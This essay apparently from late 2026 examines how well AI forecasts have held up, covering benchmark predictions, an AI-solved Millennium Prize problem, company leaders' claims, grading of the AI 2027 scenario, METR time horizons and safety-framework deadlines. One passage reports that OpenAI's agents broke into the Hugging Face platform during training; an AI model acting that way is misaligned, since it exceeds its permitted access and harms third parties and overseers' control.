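| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on the rest. Timing strongly affected the FrontierMath result, though, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score was already above the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement, a full year before the date they were forecasting. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

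Even so, this group expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd and most of the LEAP panel, answering months later, expected less than that for the end of 2026. The 421 respondents were mostly enthusiasts who had come through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, yet their forecast was more accurate than that of the more carefully chosen LEAP panel. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, but those who did were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the group's better forecast is little reason to trust its 2030 date. In the 2022 tournament, there was likewise no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

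### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest error so far concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them on 8 September 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result is that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

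The researchers expected a wait of about thirty years, but the actual wait was 21 months. The form of a survey question can double or halve the forecast wait, which is far too little to explain the difference.

Other forecasters were closer but still surprised. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts put the chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Aigazine. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question also requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof, so the September announcement did not settle it.

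In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used famous mathematical problems as their example of something nobody can predict a date for, because a solution depends on insight rather than on a predictable amount of work. Todd made a related assumption when he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. There is a gap. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI solves about 90% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest regular tier, but that only 10 of the 49 open research problems in a companion set have been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. But the gap didn't keep AI from solving famous problems for as long as Todd expected. When a company can set 10,000 agents to work on a problem, the amount of work needed to find the insight may become more predictable.

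### Company leaders and annual predictions

The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly predicted milestones too early. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that AI was not writing 90% of code by September 2025. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Amodei was roughly right about the direction at his own company, but after fourteen months the share there was only near the level he had expected within six.

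AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five and marked four of them as misses:

- Amodei's forecast about code
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years

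The one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet about Olympiad gold by 2025.

Some of these grades are debatable. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was predicting how well machines would read scans, but the site graded him on employment, citing a 17.3% rise in the number of American radiologists between 2014 and 2023. Altman, who runs OpenAI, had written only that agents "may" join the workforce. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had put the chance of a gold medal above 16%, which was more accurate than the forecasts of the tournament's experts, but it is odd to count that as a correct prediction.

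Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. His view is compatible with four misses out of five, because hit-or-miss grading doesn't distinguish a forecast that is months off from one that is decades off. Amodei's date was off by perhaps a year, and the researchers' Millennium date by 28 years. But the leaders were forecasting over much shorter periods, and Amodei's milestone took more than twice as long as he had allowed.

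In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he repeated the estimate in a 2023 interview. Other forecasts have since moved towards his, including the HLMI dates in the AI Impacts surveys. It is too soon to call his forecast accurate, since 2028 hasn't come yet. If human-level AI doesn't arrive by then, that alone won't refute a 50% forecast.

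The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest published record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48% on full hits. For predictions made up to 2024, the rate was 75% on industry, 63% on research and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The 2025 predictions did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

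One missed forecast was about shopping by AI agents. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that agents did start buying things, but neither their share of a large retailer's online sales nor spending on advertising aimed at them reached the predicted level. Lee contrasts this forecast with the newest edition's prediction, "AGI 2027", which has no definition and which nobody will be able to grade.

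Benaich publishes no probabilities, so we can't tell from the 48% whether he is well calibrated. That record would be excellent if the events were very unlikely, but poor if they were nearly certain.

### Why is a verdict difficult?

Few forecasts have been settled. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved when the institute graded them, and most of those weren't about AI. The forecasts that matter most to governments haven't been tested. The LEAP panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Errors in forecasting a test score one year ahead are only weak evidence about the accuracy of those dates.

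The way people phrase forecasts also affects which errors can show up. A forecast that "AI will do this by December" can be wrong only if AI takes longer. If AI does it in a week, the forecast counts as correct, however badly the forecaster misjudged the pace. Company leaders and the State of AI Report mostly make predictions of this kind, so their misses nearly always look like overoptimism. Other forecasts predict a score at the end of 2030. If AI beats that score in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030 is over. A count of errors in 2026 will therefore overstate how many long-range forecasts erred by expecting progress too late.

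The questions also overlap. Suppose one person had given the superforecasters' four probabilities from the 2022 tournament. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.023 × 0.072 × 0.093 × 0.201, or about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence against the forecasts. But all four depended heavily on progress in the same kind of AI model. If a single cause drove them all, the joint chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The truth is probably in between, so the tournament is decent evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, but it is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The FrontierMath and Millennium problem forecasts aren't independent of the tournament either, since they are also about mathematics.

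The choice of cases also affects how accurate forecasts look. People remember Simon and Minsky because they were famous and wrong, and the AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. Todd wrote after eighteen months of unusually fast progress and mostly covered questions about test scores and company revenue. Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

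## How accurate have milestone forecasts of AI been?

A milestone forecast can be wrong even if it names no date. People may be unable to tell whether the milestone has been reached, milestones may come in a different order than expected, or the expected consequences may not follow. So far, the milestones forecasters care about most have been hard to recognise, at least one expectation about their order was wrong, and few predictions about consequences have been fairly tested.

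### Recognising the milestone

Metaculus made one of the more careful attempts to define a general AI milestone. Its question asks when someone will build and announce the first "weakly general AI", which must meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Standard |
|---|---|
| Turing test (passing for human in conversation) | Good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a long-running chatbot contest |
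| Winograd schemas (sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret) | At least 90% correct |
| Mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | 75th percentile of human students, working from images of the exam pages |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |

A single system has to do all four, and it must be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress during the game.

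The exam and the Winograd schemas are no longer obstacles for models that can solve research problems in mathematics. It is harder to judge whether models have passed the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest criterion because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to expose the machine. But *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted the Turing test among three historic milestones that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had already reached.

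The remaining requirements are probably *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that one system must do everything. The median Metaculus forecast was once 18 October 2025, according to the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One trader there bet against that date because of those two requirements. As of March 2026, by Mollick's count, AI was approaching the full set but had not completed it.

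The Metaculus question on general AI could resolve late because its criteria include playing a video game. Companies have little to gain from training a chatbot to play it, so the date may depend on when somebody tries. The criteria could also be met too easily. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* describes someone giving GPT-5 extra training on the exam, the Winograd schemas and the game. One network would then do all three and could explain its answers, without having become better at anything else. The criteria make the question possible to settle, but the answer will be weaker evidence of general ability than the question's name suggests.

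### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that better criteria would not help, because no sudden change in AI's properties or effects will mark the arrival of AGI. They say that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their argument as being that the effects that matter depend on long-term diffusion. After a model passes a threshold, businesses still have to find uses for the technology, build products around it and reorganise their work.

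From 2019, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Why there is no AGI* reports that the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. Both companies had expert staff and a great deal of money at stake, and they evidently preferred a date to a milestone that one of them could declare on its own.

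A new AI model can have some consequences before the rest of the economy adopts it. An AI company can use the model in its own research on the day training finishes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that, in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. One person could also use a dangerous model to do harm before most businesses had adopted it.

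This reply works for particular abilities, such as automating AI research, but not for AGI as a single event. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a government would learn very little from hearing that "AGI has arrived." Their argument is much weaker against a milestone defined by the consequence it is supposed to have.

### The order of milestones

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks. The pooled answers put the 50% chance for four of the hardest ones this many years away:

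- 17 years for physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home
- 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper
- 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish
- 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within three years, but no one has made a comparable announcement about a robot wiring a house. The survey defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year if it chose to, so wiring a house might in principle already be feasible, even without a demonstration.

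Getting the order wrong is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks. Each respondent answered questions about only four tasks, so few people compared wiring with mathematics directly, and the order comes from the pooled dates. Those dates were also very uncertain. Suppose each task had a constant chance of becoming feasible each year, independently of the other. If wiring had a 50% chance of becoming feasible within 17 years and mathematics within 27, the chance that wiring would come first is 27 / (17 + 27), or 61%. That leaves a 39% chance for the actual order, so it was not very surprising. The survey's error on the date of the Millennium result was far more surprising.

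The reversal has a plausible explanation, which is also a reason to doubt other predicted orderings. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

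How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to which tasks AI will learn first. A proof that mathematicians have failed to find for decades can be easier for AI than a job that thousands of electricians do every day. A government that waited until AI had mastered skilled trades to prepare for AI that makes scientific discoveries would start too late.

### Predicted consequences

The clearest attempt to forecast a consequence comes from biology. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong general records. They estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. Participants then considered thirteen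 possible AI capabilities, including matching the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. Assuming AI could do that by early 2026, the median expert estimate was 1.5%.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. This met the condition within months of the survey, so anyone who still held the same conditional view should have raised their forecast for 2028 to about 1.5%.

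A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, even though the survey took place after August 2025, when o3 had been out for months. The respondents were not the same 68 people as in the earlier survey, and some may not have known about o3's result. Others may have trusted safeguards, or thought less of the test once an AI had passed it. Whatever the reason, a policy based on the 1.5% figure would have assumed a higher risk than a similar group of forecasters later estimated.

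Parry and colleagues were studying forecasts of an experiment that came closer to the consequence itself. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly gave some of them the internet alone and others the internet plus language models, a few with their biological safeguards removed. This is how many completed all three core tasks:

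| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the group with language models and the group without them was small enough to be chance. A model could match leading virologists on a written test without measurably helping a beginner with lab work. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with a median of 40% for the group with language models, compared with 16% from superforecasters.

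When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%.

The trial doesn't refute the 1.5% estimate. It tested beginners, but help with troubleshooting may matter more to people who already have some training. It also used models from the summer of 2025, which are far behind today's. Direct evidence will be scarce for a long time, because a year without such an epidemic is almost as likely under the higher estimate (98.5%) as under the lower one (99.7%). It would take about 190 such years to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

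If governments took the forecast seriously and acted, an uneventful 2028 would also be weak evidence about whether it was right. The median expert in the first study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

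### AI 2027 and grading by pace

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines all three kinds of prediction. It is a detailed scenario, though press reports often treated it as a firm forecast, in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group's current forecasts use three milestones before superintelligence:

- **Automated Coder:** a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
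- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

The definitions of the coder and the researcher avoid the arbitrariness of a test score by using what a company would find more valuable. But no company is likely to face either choice, so an outsider would have to guess what it would do, and the company's managers might not know either.

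In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast real events were moving through the AI 2027 scenario, rather than only marking each prediction right or wrong. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. In February 2026, they put the overall pace of the quantitative predictions at about 0.65, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

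In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027 and superintelligence follows at the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing these intervals by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 0.75. The same division, without the allowance for slower growth, gives August 2027 and the end of 2028.

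Grading this way separates the order of events from their speed. A reader who accepts the scenario's story but rejects its dates can use the grade to work out how much to stretch the timeline.

This average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that the forecasters said they had intended, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one on their published graph, which contained an error. The average also depends on the method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories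 gives 0.75.

The predicted order of milestones has also been tested less than the predicted speed. The most important part of that order runs from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, and nobody had identified an Automated Coder when Lifland and Kokotajlo did their grading. They measured how fast AI was approaching the first of these steps, which gives little evidence of whether the later ones will follow.

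### The time horizon as a stand-in

Since nobody can observe an Automated Coder directly, the AI Futures Project needed something measurable to stand for it, and it used the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. A curve of this kind is

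p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the AI has an 80% chance on three-hour tasks, because 1 / (1 + 3/12) = 0.8. This model's 50% time horizon is 12 hours and its 80% time horizon is 3.

METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and mostly involve software. The times also reflect someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than a regular employee.

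METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had been using, but its estimates were already very uncertain well below that. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 might have been barely better than the model before it, or already far beyond the forecast for December.

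By June, the measure no longer had enough difficult tasks. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

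It is harder to decide which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo first required an 80% horizon of three years, then lowered this to one year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is about 125 times the 16-hour limit beyond which METR didn't trust its measurements, or seven doublings. METR (2026) calls it "fraught" to speculate about what a horizon of months or years would mean. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, but none of the tasks in METR's suite do.

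Data from inside AI companies increase the doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of real work their models can do. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, real work would lag the extrapolations by about 20 months. Naam finds the gap is growing, which would lengthen the lag. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but an Automated Coder would have to do the kind of work the companies measure, so their figures are probably the better guide.

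### From April to November 2026

The group's forecasts moved earlier throughout 2026. These are the dates by which each forecaster gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | not given |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

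In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the change to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. But part of Kokotajlo's change came from lowering the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time and steady growth, that alone moves the date about six months earlier. The lower requirement reflects his judgment of how impressive Opus 4.6 seemed rather than a measurement of speed.

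By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw "huge weaknesses" in the time horizon, and they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They also estimated that the real world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

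Three months later, they changed their minds much more sharply, mainly because of one report. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

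Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. The speedup also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Although that scenario was too fast on most of the measures they had graded, it was therefore too slow on this speedup, which drives the rest of its events.

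All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In the group's sequence, the coder comes no later than the researcher, so Lifland must have moved his date for the coder at least two years earlier in under three months.

Not everyone was surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If so, an important milestone passed without an announcement, and an outsider had to infer it from a report that lacked much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in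 October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The 1.7 figure also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.3 times, which would challenge the August model far less. Faster growth on an index of tests also doesn't necessarily mean equally fast growth in useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

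A further weakness of one of the new forecasts is that it assumes the model behind it is sound. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. But the model gave such an acceleration only a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong. Suppose someone had thought there was a 20% chance that the model had a flaw, and that the acceleration was 30% likely if it did and 4% likely if it didn't. After seeing the acceleration, that person should put the chance of a flaw at 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.032), or about 65%. Lifland and colleagues look for errors in the model but reach no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and these support a 2027 forecast better than the February date does because they don't depend on the full model.

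## Which form makes it easier to hold people to what they said?

A date makes it easy to show that someone is late. It helps much less when people disagree about what the promise or forecast meant, as they do in several of the best-known disputes about AI dates.

### How experts defend failed predictions

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, began collecting forecasts from experts on world affairs, and he went back to them once the outcomes were known. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists their explanations for the forecasts that failed. According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, some experts said that only their timing was wrong, that the event had nearly happened, or that they had been unlucky. Others said that the conditions their forecast depended on had never held.

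Such excuses are sometimes true, so Tetlock needed a way to tell how much a failed forecast should count against an expert's view. He asked experts in advance how likely an event was if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and thinks an event has a 90% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If the event doesn't happen, then by Bayes' rule the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 36%. Tetlock called these commitments reputational bets, and he found that experts who lost them changed their minds much less than the rule required.

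When a dated forecast fails, the natural defence is that it was just off on timing. Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and a defender could point out that the share at Anthropic had passed 80% after fourteen. The strength of this defence depends on how sure Amodei was. Suppose he thought there was a 90% chance of it happening within six months, and that the chance was the same in each month until it happened. The probability of still waiting after fourteen months would then be 0.1^(14/6), or about 1 in 200, so the delay would be strong evidence that he had misjudged the pace. If he thought the chance within six months was 50%, the probability would be about 1 in 5, and the delay would be only weak evidence. He gave no probability, so people can keep arguing about how much the delay counts against him.

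Waiting long enough can test the excuse that a forecast was only a few years early. *Long range subjective probability* returns to questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, the last of which nobody could settle until 2022. By then, an expert who had only been early would look much better than one who was simply wrong. Few governments can rely on this test, though, because they would have to wait 25 years to find out whose advice to trust.

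A missed conditional forecast can also be excused on the grounds that its condition wasn't met. The AI Futures Project's current dates for automated coding assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models that summer, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. On a strict reading, the condition has already failed. A two-week pause would hardly affect a forecast for 2030, but a year-long one would, so someone has to decide how long a pause can last before the forecast no longer counts.

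### Deadlines for safety frameworks

Many people think dates are easier to enforce than conditions, and the record of AI companies' safety frameworks partly supports this view. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for evaluating their models against "red lines", levels of risk they would not accept. They also promised to publish these policies by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

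About a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Mistral had published no framework. Meta had published one shortly before the summit, and xAI had produced a draft that, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, consisted largely of placeholders. Mistral's failure was obvious once the deadline passed, but somebody had to read the other two companies' documents to judge whether they were good enough.

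xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then set itself a second deadline by saying that it would finish its framework within three months. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that the company had missed it, only days after it passed. No one needed access to xAI's models or internal documents to establish this.

Being caught had little visible effect on xAI. In July, the company released its Grok 4 model without any safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul deadline.

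The framework was in one sense easy to check, because it set a numerical limit. xAI would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. A company forced by a deadline to publish something can still choose a standard that is easy to meet.

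xAI did better with its next deadline. California's law on transparency in frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which says that it complies with the law, is dated 30 December. The law carries fines, which the Seoul promise did not, and that probably mattered more than the date. But xAI also had a framework to build on by then, so this is weak evidence about what fines achieve.

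A case involving Google shows why conditional promises are harder to police. When Google updated Deep Think, its system for hard reasoning problems, it said that its evaluations of an earlier model still applied and that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Model Republic infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google owed the public a new report only if the model was new, and only Google knew that for certain, whereas anyone could check the date and see that xAI was late.

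### OpenAI's research goals

It is harder to check whether a company has achieved a research goal than whether it has published a document. OpenAI has announced three dated goals:

| Goal | Announced | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI says it has reached the goal |
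| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | OpenAI reports "strong progress" |

For the first goal, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at that point. The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. In September 2026, the company wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement. Technically, OpenAI can't miss the goal until July 2027. A distant date can therefore protect a company for years after it has abandoned the plan, and in this case outsiders learned far more from the departures than from the deadline.

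OpenAI seems to have met its goal for the research intern, which it announced on 6 September 2026, within the month it had named. Sam Altman had set the goal in a livestream in October 2025, as Bellan (2025) reported that day in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. He admitted at the time that OpenAI might "totally fail". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the intern should handle packages of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

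The definition in the September 2026 announcement seems less demanding. OpenAI now describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and doesn't mention proposing experiments. OpenAI also reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that high-level planning remains a minimal part of what its agents produce. Three weeks later, another OpenAI researcher said that the models could complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

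Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Meeting the date therefore proves little by itself. The claim could still be true. A human intern also needs supervision, and OpenAI was open about how often people had to step in.

The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) tried to apply a stricter definition, which required an "autonomous" system. In October it estimated a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement met this definition. The announcement was already public, so most of the remaining uncertainty was about what the words meant. The same problem could easily return with the automated researcher. Altman called it a "true" automated AI researcher in 2025, while OpenAI now says it will work "under human supervision", and people could reasonably disagree about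 how much supervision a true researcher may need.

### When a date draws the attention

Dates are memorable, which can lead people to hold forecasters to things they never said. The AI Futures Project put a year in the title of its scenario *AI 2027*, and some readers took the year for a confident prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reply that they were never confident AGI would arrive in 2027. They name the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* among the outlets that implied otherwise.

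The confusion grew when the group published a new model and several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its date. The newspapers compared 2027, which had been the forecasters' mode (the single year they considered most likely), with new figures based on medians. A median is the point by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened.

An invented forecast shows how misleading this is. Suppose someone gives AGI these chances of arriving in each year, with the other half spread thinly over later decades:

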